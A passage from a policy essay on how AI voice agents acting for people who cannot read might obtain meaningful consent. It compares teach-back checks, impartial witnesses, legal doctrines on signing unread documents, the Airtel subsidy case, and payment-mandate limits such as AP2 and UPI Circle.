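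The closest test of a full explaining conversation is *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight language models explained hospital discharge plans to patients simulated by another model. Each patient had a set personality, level of schooling and memory. Afterwards the patient answered six open questions, and a third model marked the answers against reference answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 70% of the required topics, weighted by importance, and its patients scored 72% on comprehension. Distrustful and anxious patients understood less, whichever model explained the plan.

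A simulated patient can't show how much a real one would learn, but the gap in coverage doesn't depend on the simulation in the same way. The GPT-5 models all scored at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity and responsiveness but left out about a third of the material. A conversation can sound excellent and still omit an essential point, which is a good reason to keep the list of required points outside the model and have ordinary code check them off.

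People should probably write that list too. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, but the model made errors when it went beyond the source text.

In *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026) propose combining speech recognition, automatic scoring of what patients say back, and stricter checks for riskier procedures. Their proposal rests on indirect evidence from outside dentistry. None of these studies tried the whole process by voice with people who cannot read.

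### Matching the check to the stakes

People would not put up with teach-back for every small act. If each of the six things Rekha must understand took half a minute, she would spend three minutes answering questions before the agent paid a shopkeeper 250 rupees. MacQueen and colleagues point to the same burden in trials, where staff and participants spend time going over things the participant already understands. AHRQ quotes a clinic where a trainee doctor's visits became shorter as she practised teach-back, but teach-back can't save time on a payment that takes only seconds.

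Supporters of the second view can accept this and still keep the check for acts that could do real harm. A developer might set levels like these:

| Act | Check before acting |
|---|---|
| Reading out an account balance | None beyond identifying the caller |
| Paying 250 rupees to a shopkeeper she has paid before | Read back the name and amount, then ask for a yes |
| Paying someone new, or an amount that is large for her | One open question about who gets the money and whether she can get it back |
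| Enrolling in a benefit | Teach-back on each required point |
| Taking out a loan | Teach-back, then a second check on another day |

An act's place in the table should depend on how much she could lose compared with what she has, whether anyone can reverse it, what it reveals about her, and whether she has done it before. The developer also has to count related acts together, or ten payments of 250 rupees within an hour would each be treated as small.

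Under this scheme, the two views agree about the payment to Ramesh and disagree about the enrolment. A defender of the first view may say that Rekha is an adult and can tell the agent to skip the questions. She can reasonably waive the details, as people do when they hand a form to an accountant. But she can't waive knowing what the act is, because without that knowledge it is unclear what she has asked for. The agent could respect her impatience by asking only what she expects to happen.

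### When a test shuts people out

A check meant to protect people who cannot read may keep them from getting services. In Botswana, 73% of people with no formal education passed the first quiz on their first attempt, compared with 89% of those with education beyond secondary school. The National Academies' *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015) reports a study in which researchers read a simple consent form aloud and asked seven true/false questions. Only 28% of people answered all seven correctly the first time, and people with lower literacy tended to need more rounds.

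The test may be at fault. One statement in the Botswana quiz said in English that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage. Eight independent translators later agreed that the Setswana version said the medicine would help protect the liver. The mistranslation changed the correct answer from true to false, so the original marking penalised people who knew that the medicine did not protect the liver. If many of an agent's callers miss the same point, the developer should check the explanation and the marking before blaming the callers.

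Allowing repeated attempts removes much of the problem. In the study the National Academies describe, another 52% of people passed on the second round and the remaining 20% on the third, so a limit of one attempt would have turned away most people who could learn the material. Even in Botswana, where the limit was two attempts, only 25 of the 4,018 people who agreed to screening were ineligible because they had failed the quiz twice.

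What happens after the last failed attempt matters more for a public service than for a trial. The protocol in *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* makes people ineligible after three failed attempts, which is defensible when they would still receive ordinary care. But Rekha may be entitled to the maternity money whether or not she can explain the form, and losing it could hurt her more than enrolling without fully understanding where her data goes. The developer should therefore require her to understand only the points where a misunderstanding would harm her.

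A user who fails the check also need not be refused. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* provides for a surrogate decision-maker when someone cannot show understanding after several attempts. That would go too far for Rekha, who can decide for herself and may only have been given a bad explanation. Her agent could instead save her answers, leave the form unsent and offer to connect her with a health worker, who can explain it in person and enrol her if she wants.

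## The third view: involve another person

The agent in the last example offers Rekha a health worker's help only after its own explanations have failed. On the third view, another person should take part from the start, at least in serious acts, because the agent cannot check itself. It fills in the form, explains the form to Rekha and records her answer. If it gets the form wrong, its explanation and recording will match the mistake.

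Suppose the agent opens an application for a mothers' life insurance policy and mistakes it for the maternity benefit form. It tells Rekha that an office will send her money. She repeats this in her own words, and the agent marks her answer correct. The recording shows that she understood a clear explanation, but she now owes a monthly premium. Teach-back checks whether Rekha understood the agent, so it can't detect that the agent misunderstood the form. Anyone who could read the form's first line would notice the mistake.

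A company that earns a commission on the policy also has little reason to look for such mistakes. Supporters of this view therefore want a witness, separate from the explainer, to confirm that Rekha heard the truth. The witness must be able to read the form and must not work for whoever wrote it. Medical research and the law both have versions of this rule.

### The impartial witness

Drug trials follow good clinical practice, a standard from the ICH, an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers. Its current version, E6(R3), calls for an impartial witness whenever a participant cannot read. ACRP's *Impartial Witness*, a glossary entry from a professional body for clinical researchers, defines the witness as someone who is independent of the trial and whom the people running it cannot unfairly influence. The witness also reads the consent form and anything else the staff hand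 over or read aloud, and can therefore compare the researcher's spoken explanation with the written text, which the participant cannot do.

The witness attends the whole discussion, in person or remotely. The participant agrees orally, and signs and dates the form if she can. The witness then signs to attest that the researcher explained the information accurately, that the participant apparently understood it, and that she consented freely. The researcher who led the discussion also signs to attest to these three points, so two people with different interests vouch for them.

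The word "apparently" is fair because a witness can notice confusion or pressure but can't see what someone believes. The witness would have more evidence of understanding if she also heard a teach-back, so the two checks work well together.

The definition requires independence from the trial but not from the participant. Rekha's mother-in-law could qualify, even if she is the person Rekha finds hardest to contradict. A rule for agents would need to cover both.

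### A recording, a witness and a thumbprint

Greenley, Tamambang and colleagues (2024), in *SUCCEED Africa*, describe a full procedure for a pilot study of community support for people with psychosis in Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Malawi. The researcher first asks everyone whether they are comfortable reading and writing in English or a local language. For anyone who isn't, the protocol continues as follows:

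1. The team finds an impartial witness.
2. The researcher plays a standard recording of the information sheet, in the most common local language at that site, to the participant and the witness together.
3. The researcher answers questions.
4. The participant marks the form with a thumbprint or an X.
5. The witness signs to attest that the participant received the information as the sheet gives it.
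6. The researcher signs to attest that the explanation was accurate and that the participant understood it, in the witness's presence.

With a recording, the researcher who wants the person to enrol no longer chooses the words. The protocol also gives the witness a narrower job than the ICH does. She vouches for what the participant heard, and only the researcher vouches that the participant understood it. A stranger can do this job reliably because she only has to compare a recording with a page. But the claim of understanding then depends on the researcher, who has an interest in making it.

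A thumbprint shows who marked a consent form, but an X hardly shows even that unless someone saw the person make it. Neither shows what the person heard beforehand. *Facilitators, barriers, and strategies* (Minja, Minja and colleagues, 2025), a study of tuberculosis screening in Dar es Salaam, provided for a fingerprint and a witness when participants could not read, and the investigator also assessed each participant's understanding.

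An agent could follow much the same steps. The benefit office would record a Hindi explanation of what enrolling does, and the agent would play that recording instead of composing its own. A health worker would join the call with the completed form open on her screen. She would see at once if it was an insurance form, and she could catch a wrong clinic or month. Before the agent submitted anything, she would give her name and confirm that the form matched what Rekha had heard and said.

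### Signing what one cannot read

For more than four centuries, English law has dealt with people who depend on somebody else's explanation. The defence of *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed", lets a person disown a document that carries her signature. According to Connell's history of the defence, *Not My Doctrine?* (2016), it at first covered only people who had not physically executed the deed. Thoroughgood's Case extended it in 1582 to blind and illiterate people who had relied on a false explanation.

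CounselStack's *Smentek v. Cornhauser* quotes an old report of the case, according to which it made no difference who gave the false explanation. On that principle, a wrong explanation from an agent should count as much as one from a neighbour. But the summary in *Thoroughgood's case; Thoroughgood v Cole; Throwgood v Turnor, Moore* adds that a deed binds an illiterate person who signs without asking anyone to read it to him. A Canadian judgment in the UBCIC collection describes another old rule that gave that request some force, because even a man with a duty to make a deed could refuse to seal it until somebody present could read it to him.

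In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), the court applied the defence to ordinary written contracts. The judge said a signature had no force if "the mind of the signer did not accompany" it. Connell points out that most other ways of escaping a contract depend partly on what the other side did or knew. This defence depends only on the signer and makes the document void against everyone, including a lender who acted honestly.

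Courts have kept the defence narrow for that reason. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a woman with broken glasses signed away the lease of her house, believing she was protecting her right to live there. The House of Lords rejected her plea. A signer must now prove that the document differs fundamentally from what she thought it was, and that she was not careless. Being unable to read makes this easier to prove, but under *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead* (1993), even an illiterate signer must show that he acted responsibly and carefully for someone in his circumstances.

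Relying on other people can meet that test. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a man who could not understand English succeeded because he had relied on those present at the signing. Two sisters who trusted their brother, a solicitor, lost in *National Provincial Bank v Jackson* (1886). The judge did not think they were negligent, but they had known that the deeds dealt with their houses in some way.

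This defence could do little for Rekha. An insurance policy might differ enough from a benefit application for the defence to apply, but a payment of 2,500 rupees instead of 250 is still the payment she meant to make, only larger. These cases also all concern signed documents, and a court might treat a spoken yes differently. Her biggest difficulty would be proving what the agent told her when the company that runs it holds the recording, and a witness would give her evidence that the company does not control.

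### Duties on whoever writes the document

Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda have statutes that put duties on the writer. Ghana's dates from 1912, when it was the Gold Coast and people paid letter-writers to produce their documents. Under the text in Ghana Law Finder's *Illiterates' Protection Ordinance, 1951* (1951), anyone who writes a document for an illiterate person, paid or unpaid, must:

- read it over and explain it correctly, or have someone else do so;
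- have the person sign it, mark it or touch the pen that makes the mark;
- write his own full name and address on it;
- state his fee on it and give a receipt.

Writers who charged also needed a yearly licence and could not exceed a set price per fifty words. A first offence could bring a fine or a month in prison. The ordinance exempted lawyers and salaried clerks.

Under the Nigerian wording quoted in PaulPipar's *Edokpolo & Co. Ltd. v. Samson Ohenhen & Anor*, a writer who adds his name and address to a document is stating that it follows the person's instructions and that she heard it read and explained before signing. A judge in Legalpedia's *Djukpan Debesi vs Rhorhadjor Orovuyovbe and Anor* said the address is there so that the writer can be traced. In Uganda, a writer commits an offence if this implied statement is false, under ULII's *The Illiterates Protection Act* (1918).

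The countries also disagree about whom to protect. In Legalpedia's *Mallam Momo Gusan Anor vs Paterson Zochonis Co Ltd*, a Nigerian judge thought it absurd to call a man illiterate because he could not read the language of one particular document. Uganda's Act defines illiteracy by the script or language of the document, so it would count that man as illiterate. The Ugandan definition suits agents better, because someone who reads Hindi but not English cannot check a form that an agent completes in English.

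A Nigerian case comes closest to the argument for a separate witness. A union in Calabar sued a man over a loan of just under £14. He had put his thumbprint to a promissory note written by the union's then secretary, but the note lacked the details that the law required of the writer. Nigeria's High Court (East) (1961) held that a writer who benefits from such a defective document may not repair it by calling evidence that the borrower heard it explained. A third party may call such evidence. If a lender's own agent drafted and explained a loan but left out the required details, the same reasoning would bar the lender from relying on the agent's recording.

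The union won, however. The judge accepted that the secretary had written the note at the borrower's request and not as the union's agent, so the union counted as a third party and could use his testimony. A bank could try the same argument about an AI agent, since Rekha asked it to fill in the form. Any modern version of these statutes would have to specify whom the AI agent is writing for.

Courts have also declined to treat the formalities as proof. In the Supreme Court of Ghana's *Sodzedo Akuteye vrs Adjoa Nyakoah* (2018), some of a dead man's children challenged the sale of his house. He could not read, and the sale papers lacked the customary clause saying that someone had read them to him. The court held that such a clause creates only a presumption, which evidence can overturn, and that whoever relies on the document must show that the signer understood it. The buyer did this by describing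 the meeting in detail, including how the old man took the papers from under his seat. Her account was supported by the man who had introduced her to the seller and by one of the sons, although his siblings accused him of arranging the sale. The court relied on people who had been in the room, and there might be no such witness to a call between Rekha and an agent.

### Helpers in practice

A helper, unlike a witness, takes part in the task. Researchers call using a device through somebody else intermediated technology use. It was already common in the Indian field research described earlier, and relatives and shopkeepers in Lahore install apps for other people. Some helpers only press the buttons while the user decides. Others also tell her what is on the screen, or do the whole task and report back. The more a helper takes over, the more the user's position resembles her position with an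 agent, because she depends on one party both to do the work and to describe it.

Helpers can earn trust through shared experience, which an agent lacks. In Dar es Salaam, former drug users screen current drug users for tuberculosis, bring them their results and accompany those who test positive to a clinic, where they register and start treatment. Minja and colleagues found that current users trusted these workers because the workers had lived the same way. A health worker who enrols women from her own village might earn similar trust. However, 10 of the 22 interviewees were the workers themselves, and the study asked about acceptance of the service but did not test whether people understood what they were registering for.

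A helper's knowledge of the user also has limits. Greenley and colleagues planned to have relatives fill in a quality-of-life questionnaire on behalf of participants with psychosis, then check those answers against the participants' own, which they treat as the standard. A developer should be at least as cautious about letting Rekha's husband answer for her, since she has no difficulty deciding for herself.

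Trust also makes abuse easier. The woman in the *Saunders* case signed because her nephew's business partner lied to her about the document. A health worker has less to gain than he did, but if the programme pays her for each enrolment, she has a reason to rush the explanation or enrol someone who hasn't agreed.

### The Airtel Payments Bank accounts

The same problem arose on a national scale in India in 2017, when phone companies were verifying their subscribers through Aadhaar, the national identity system. Eastern Eye reported that the Aadhaar authority had received information that Airtel's retailers were opening Airtel Payments Bank accounts for customers during the check. The Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology's *Siphoning off Subsidy Funds of Subscribers* (2018), an answer to parliament, adds that the companies linked the new accounts to the system that routes government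 benefits.

The government pays a subsidy for cooking gas into whichever account a person most recently linked to Aadhaar, so the subsidy began to arrive in the new Airtel accounts. Firstpost's *Bharti Airtel tells NPCI* (2017), a news agency report that cites unnamed sources, put the total at 1.9 billion rupees for 3.1 million subscribers. Many subscribers did not know where the money had gone, and oil companies received a large number of complaints about missing subsidies.

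Airtel maintained that it had opened no account without the customer's consent, but the regulators did not accept this. In December 2017, the Aadhaar authority suspended the identity-check licences of both Airtel and its bank and charged each company 12.7 million rupees. BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017) called the suspension the authority's strongest action yet. The Reserve Bank of India (2018) inspected the bank after complaints about consent, found that it had broken the rules and fined it 50 million rupees. Airtel returned the subsidies with interest, according to the Ministry of Petroleum & Natural Gas's *Gas Subsidy Through Post Offices* (2018).

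These customers had someone beside them who could read the screen, as the third view recommends, and many of them could presumably read too. That did not protect them, because the retailer was working for the company that gained from the new account, and would therefore have failed the ICH's test of independence. A customer who came in about her phone also had no reason to ask about a bank.

The remedies separated the two transactions. The authority restored Airtel's licence for phone verification only, and prohibited it from using the check to obtain consent for bank accounts or other products. The Reserve Bank stopped payments banks from relying on identity checks by phone companies (Ministry of Finance, *New Verification Rule for Payment Banks*, 2018). The authority also ordered Airtel to tell customers by text message that their benefits were going to their old accounts again, but a customer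 who could not read would have needed a helper to learn this.

### Privacy, relatives and cost

The most obvious objection, which supporters of the first view also raise, is that a witness learns about Rekha's pregnancy. Rekha may have called an agent to avoid telling a neighbour. The women in the Indian phone survey answered more questions for a voice agent than for a volunteer. That doesn't prove that privacy was the reason, but it doesn't support the assumption that women prefer a person.

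A remote witness in another district would reduce this problem. The ICH already allows remote attendance, and the software could hide Rekha's surname and ID digits from the witness, although the witness could not then check them. The witness would also miss anything she could not hear, such as a husband nodding or shaking his head beside the phone.

Relatives are a harder problem. A husband who hears about the maternity money may insist on receiving it, or forbid the application. Rekha can't choose a helper freely if she must account for the choice to her family, so the usual reply, letting her choose her own, isn't enough. The service can improve her position by always offering a stranger as an alternative and by letting her replace a helper without notifying the old one. This matters more if the helper also gets a message after each payment. A witness should have no veto. If she won't attest,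 she should say why, and Rekha should be able to ask for another witness.

Cost and scarcity are easier to estimate. If a consent call takes ten minutes, one witness can attend 42 in a seven-hour day, or about 10,000 in a year of 240 working days. A scheme that enrols a million women a year would then need roughly 100 full-time witnesses, which seems affordable for a national benefit. Using witnesses for payments of 250 rupees would make no sense, because people make those far more often. Remote witnesses also ease the shortage of readers in places where few people can read, as long as they speak the caller's language.

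A second program could do part of the job for less. If the benefit office ran its own software to read the incoming form and describe it to Rekha, the description would expose the insurance mistake. But the software would be worse than a person at noticing pressure on Rekha, and if it used the same model as the agent, it might misread the form in the same way.

Most supporters of this view can therefore accept requiring witnesses only for serious acts. The Nigerian state where the *Edokpolo* dispute arose made a similar distinction. An illiterate person could thumbprint an ordinary letter with only the writer present, but the state would not register his land deed unless he executed it before a magistrate, a customary court president or a justice of the peace. Taking out a loan or enrolling in a benefit through an agent could likewise require a witness.

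Even then, Rekha shouldn't lose the benefit just because no witness was free that week. The office could accept her application on the day she calls, which protects her place, and have the witness go through it with her before the first payment.

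## The fourth view: limit what the agent may do

Supporters of the fourth view want everyday payments to be safe even when Rekha has misunderstood them. Nobody would pay for a witness to a 250-rupee payment, and she won't sit through teach-back every time she buys rice. Instead, her bank, or another party the agent cannot overrule, limits how much the agent can spend, whom it can pay and for how long. A mistake then costs her little, whether the agent misheard her, she misheard the agent or a fraudster tricked them both.

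Supporters also doubt that understanding protects people who can read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all the students missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

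The first three views are meant to give Rekha an understanding that these students lacked. If the students are reasonably safe online, it is mostly because laws and technical controls restrict what companies can do to them, whatever they accept. The fourth view would give Rekha the same kind of protection.

### Two critiques of consent

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that telling someone something is an act directed at a particular listener, which succeeds only if she can follow what is said and judge whether to believe it. Extra detail can make it fail. They argue that consent procedures mistakenly treat communication as passing information from speaker to listener, so that a longer disclosure makes for better consent.

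They also point out that people consent to an act under a particular description. Rekha may agree to "register for the maternity money" without agreeing to "tell a government office I'm pregnant", although both describe the same act. Any act has countless descriptions and consequences, so no explanation can cover them all, and fully specific consent is impossible.

Manson and O'Neill conclude that consent should have a narrower role. People already owe each other duties not to injure, deceive or coerce. Consent waives a particular requirement for a particular purpose, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her, and leaves the others in force. On this view, Rekha's yes waives the rule against taking money from her account, but only for 250 rupees and only for Ramesh. The agent's provider must still not deceive her or handle her money carelessly. O'Neill's earlier paper, *Some Limits of Informed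 Consent* (2003), recommends letting people control how much information they receive and take back consent they have given.

Daniel Solove, a US privacy scholar, argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that consent in privacy law is mostly a fiction. American companies often post a notice and treat anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed. European law requires people to agree actively, but they face more requests than they can consider, and even experts cannot fully predict what an algorithm will do with personal data.

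Solove would keep consent but have the law treat most of it as "murky", meaning somewhere between consent and no consent. Murky consent would give a company only a weak, restricted licence to use someone's data, and regulators could declare that licence invalid. The company would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them and to avoid unreasonable risk.

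### Duties on the provider

A duty of loyalty would require the company behind Rekha's agent to put her interests first when they conflict with its own. The company could not take a commission for steering her towards an insurance policy, or have the agent talk her into a higher spending limit. A duty of care would require it to test the agent on callers who speak her dialect and to fix the errors it found.

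Both duties apply regardless of what the user understood. The Airtel dispute was partly about whether customers had consented at thousands of shop counters. Under a duty of loyalty, regulators could have asked the simpler question of how it helped a customer to move her gas subsidy into an account she didn't know about.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. Large enough fines could make that conduct unprofitable, but only if someone discovers the breach. A customer who can't read her bank statement may never notice a small overcharge. Technical limits don't depend on her noticing, so supporters want them in addition to the duties.

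### Kinds of limit

The available limits protect against different mistakes:

- A spending cap stops a payment of 2,500 rupees when Rekha said 250, but it doesn't stop 250 rupees from going to the wrong person.
- A list of allowed payees stops payments to strangers, but not overpayments to someone on the list.
- Reserved funds are a sum set aside in advance, and the agent can spend nothing else.
- A waiting period gives her time to cancel, provided that she learns what is about to happen.
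- A reversible act is one that she can undo afterwards, such as an order that the shop will take back.
- An expiry date ends the permission even if she forgets that she gave it.

Spending caps and expiry dates need to be set together, because the total that can be spent depends on both. Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* describes an Indian payment app that lets a customer allow another person to spend up to 15,000 rupees a month from her account for up to five years, or 900,000 rupees in total.

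### How a mandate works

A mandate is a permission given in advance that lets an agent act repeatedly within stated limits. Google announced the best-documented design for agents, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. Work on it as a standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. AP2 depends on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer match if anyone alters the text. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the longer AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase in the user's absence works like this:

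1. The user describes what she wants. The agent repeats the task back to her and drafts an "open" mandate, which can limit the payees, the amount per payment, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay.
2. A separate program, the "trusted surface", shows her the limits, checks who she is, for example by fingerprint, and signs the mandate. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so that no other program can use it.
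3. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the exact order and price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order.
5. The company that holds her payment details compares the closed mandate with her payment limits before it releases anything. The merchant checks the order against her limits on what to buy and from whom.
6. If both checks pass, the payment goes through and each side issues a signed receipt. If either fails, the agent gets an error.

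The documentation includes a sample mandate that lets the agent buy one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for at most $200 within an hour. The agent buys them for $199.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It doesn't let a language model run the trusted surface or perform the checks, which must happen in ordinary, predictable code. This would matter a great deal to Rekha, because an agent could otherwise tell her she was approving 500 rupees when the amount was 5,000. The trusted surface is normally a screen, but a phone menu that played recorded numbers and took her answer by keypad could also work without a language model.

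However, one company may play several or even all of these roles, which weakens the separation between them. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's agreement, which is weaker evidence in a dispute with that provider.

Procedures for cancelling a mandate are less developed than those for creating one. AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but the specification has no procedure for cancelling early. BIAN, a banking standards body, has proposed an extra layer of controls on top of AP2. Its *Agent Governance Protocol* objects that under AP2's first version, removing an agent meant manually updating every payment processor's list of approved agents. Cancelling is simpler when the user's bank holds the mandate, because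 the bank can delete it and refuse later payments.

### Limits on India's payment network

India is the most useful test because Rekha would probably pay through its Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, which handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026, according to *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026).

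UPI already has an account-sharing tool called UPI Circle. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two forms of delegation. With partial delegation, another person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN. With full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to 5,000 rupees each and 15,000 a month.

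In October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software, including AI agents. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, gives the same two caps and adds further conditions. The user must approve the link with two-factor authentication while both devices are close together. The agent can pay only merchants in India and can spend at most 5,000 rupees in total during the first 24 hours. Before each payment, the user's bank must check the identity of both the device and the user. Dubey's *UPI on Internet of Things* adds that the permission lapses after six months without use and that the account holder remains liable.

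With the other tool, Reserve Pay, the customer gives one approval to set aside money in her account for a particular merchant, who can then take several payments from it without asking again. *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from the Indian payments company Pine Labs, gives the maximum as 10,000 rupees for 90 days. In September, Apetrei (2026) gave the same cap as $105.44 in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* and reported that it might change for agents.

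Pine Labs built its own agent protocol, P3P, on these blocks and on one-time mandates. The user authorises the agent once, and it can then choose, negotiate and pay without asking her again, as ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reported in June. The first service to use P3P, the savings platform Gullak, lets an agent buy digital gold when the price reaches the user's target. Another company, Grantex, supplies the spending controls and the record of the agent's actions.

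Revoking a block may be harder than creating one. NPCI's *Brand Guideline Reserve Pay* shows customers removing it in either the merchant's app or their UPI app, but Pine Labs says the UPI app has no such option and customers must ask the merchant. Rekha would have to find her way through an app in the first case and persuade the shop in the second. Reserve Pay also requires no notice before each payment. *NPCI Circulars*, a third-party summary, says the bank must notify her of debits, but a notice after the money has gone can't help her stop the payment.

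NPCI has been developing the Unified Agentic Protocol, a common standard for agents on UPI. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters story from 1 September, said the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Apetrei reported that it would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, with rules set by the customer, an audit trail and a framework for liability.

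NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September, but told the industry the night before that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the protocol needed clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. NPCI expected to spend a few months on concerns such as user protection and who pays when an agent goes wrong. In late October, executives from Visa, Amazon Pay and the payments firm Juspay were still calling for clear rules on authorisation and liability in Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026).

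The central bank has since proposed its own limits for all digital payments. Under the draft described in Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026), published on 23 November, banks would have to let customers cap each payment, each payee and each day's total. They would also have to offer a "stop switch" that blocks new outgoing payments. The draft is open for comment until 14 December.

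These controls would suit Rekha, since the bank would enforce them and the agent couldn't change them. But the draft doesn't fully cover agents. The stop switch would leave existing recurring mandates running, so it might not stop an agent that already holds one. The central bank also dropped an earlier proposal to delay certain large transfers by an hour. It kept a plan to let customers name a trusted person who must approve transfers above a chosen amount, but Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) notes that the plan excludes UPI transfers, merchant payments and recurring mandates. An agent would probably use one of those three.

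### What Rekha could lose

Suppose Rekha has 6,000 rupees in her account. UPI Circle's national caps would barely protect her, because they would allow two payments of 3,000, which would empty it. She needs limits that fit her budget, say 500 rupees per payment and 1,000 a month, with Ramesh and a pharmacy as the only allowed payees.

| Limits | Agent hears 2,500 instead of 250 | Agent picks another Ramesh | Worst month |
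|---|---|---|---|
| None | She overpays Ramesh by 2,250 | A stranger gets 250 | Strangers get all 6,000 |
| Cap only | Bank refuses | A stranger gets 250 | Strangers get 1,000 |
| List only | She overpays Ramesh by 2,250 | Bank refuses | Ramesh or the pharmacy gets all 6,000 |
| Cap, list and one-day delay | Bank refuses | Bank refuses | Ramesh or the pharmacy gets 1,000, or nothing if she cancels in time |

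The list also helps her in a way the worst-month figures don't measure. If the agent pays Ramesh by mistake, she can walk into his shop and ask for her money back, whereas she may never find a stranger. But she depends on his honesty, and if she already owes him money he may keep the extra. The list also has to record his account as well as his name, or the agent could add the wrong Ramesh at the start and pay him every time.

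The delay helps only if she hears about the payment while she can still cancel it, for instance through a call from the bank that evening. She may also have to wait for the rice, because Ramesh may not hand it over until he has been paid. A sensible compromise would be to let small payments to familiar shops go through at once and delay only larger payments, payments to new payees and any change to the limits.

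Even the strictest row allows errors below the cap. If the agent pays 350 rupees instead of 250, the bank sees an ordinary payment to an allowed shop. Under UPI Circle the account holder is liable, so the limits reduce the loss but don't shift it to the company whose agent made the mistake. A duty of care could shift it by requiring the provider to refund any payment that didn't match the user's request, unless it can show that she asked for it.

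### The problem of understanding returns at set-up

To approve one payment, Rekha needs to know who will get the money and how much, but to approve a mandate she has to picture payments that nobody has made yet. She has to understand that "up to 500" is a ceiling, not a price, that the monthly total is separate, that the agent won't ask again, and that her permission continues until it expires or she ends it. Seth gives the example of telling an agent to restock the usual groceries each week for under 2,000 rupees, then asks what happens if it buys a cheaper product that the family doesn't normally use. Such a purchase would be within the limits, but Rekha might still not want it.

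Manson and O'Neill's argument about descriptions strengthens this objection. If agreeing to an act under one description doesn't mean agreeing to it under others, then agreeing to "groceries under 2,000" doesn't mean agreeing to each item in the basket. Critics can therefore say that the fourth view moves the difficult consent earlier and makes it more abstract.

Set-up on UPI also assumes that the customer can read. NPCI requires written help text on the pages where she chooses and sets up Reserve Pay, but only recommends a video, animation or infographic.

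Supporters reasonably reply that a low default limits how much money a user can lose through a misunderstanding. If every mandate starts at 500 rupees for one shop and lasts a month, Rekha can misunderstand it completely and lose no more than 500. She can then learn from what happens, as people do with a prepaid phone. The agent could also wait until she has approved several payments to Ramesh herself before it offers to make the next ones without asking, so that the abstract rule describes something she has already done.

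Set-up also happens rarely, so it is a good time for checks that would be too slow for each payment. Two minutes of teach-back once a month is bearable. Raising a limit should require teach-back again, but one spoken word should be enough to lower the limit or cancel.

The fourth view therefore still requires the user to understand some things, but far fewer. Rekha must know that the agent can spend without asking, the most it can spend, and how to stop it, but she doesn't need to foresee each purchase.

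### Data and enrolments

A rupee cap does not protect her when the enrolment is sent to the wrong office, because the form is free to submit but contains her pregnancy details and ID digits. An expiry date cannot retrieve this information once that office has copied it.

Some of the same methods still apply, though. The agent's permission could cover only six named answers and one recipient, the benefit office. This would catch the earlier mix-up with the insurance form, because the insurer isn't the permitted recipient. India's data protection act similarly limits consent to the personal data necessary for the stated purpose.

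Acts can also be made easier to undo. The agent could prepare the form and hold it for a day. The office could treat the application as provisional for a month and let her correct it without losing her place. Indian insurance rules already give new policyholders a period in which to cancel.

These limits would not catch a wrong clinic or month on the correct form, because the error looks like a valid answer. Someone still has to check the content of enrolments, so the fourth view works best alongside the second or third.

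### When limits shut people out

Suppose Rekha goes into labour at night and the taxi to the hospital costs 800 rupees. Her 500-rupee cap blocks the payment. Supporters can answer that the cap restricts the agent, not Rekha, who can still pay in cash or with her PIN. That works if she has another way to pay. But if she relies on the agent because she can't use the payment app, the cap in practice restricts her too.

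The service could reduce this risk by adding the hospital and a taxi firm to her list in advance with a higher cap, and by letting her call someone at the bank to approve one larger payment. Both take some planning, and the phone line has to be open at night.

Existing limits also exclude people in less obvious ways. Dubey reports that UPI Circle admits only paid software profiles, so an agent that a charity or government gives away might not qualify. It also allows payments only to merchants, which could exclude Ramesh if he takes payments through a personal account. Reserving funds is hard on someone with little money. If Rekha blocks 2,000 rupees for one shop, she can't use that third of her savings elsewhere until she cancels the block or it expires.

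UPI's caps apply to every customer. An agent could likewise start every user at a strict limit, which each person could raise after a check. This would avoid singling out Rekha and other people who can't read, and would also protect the students who never read the terms.

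## Whether hearing an explanation produces understanding

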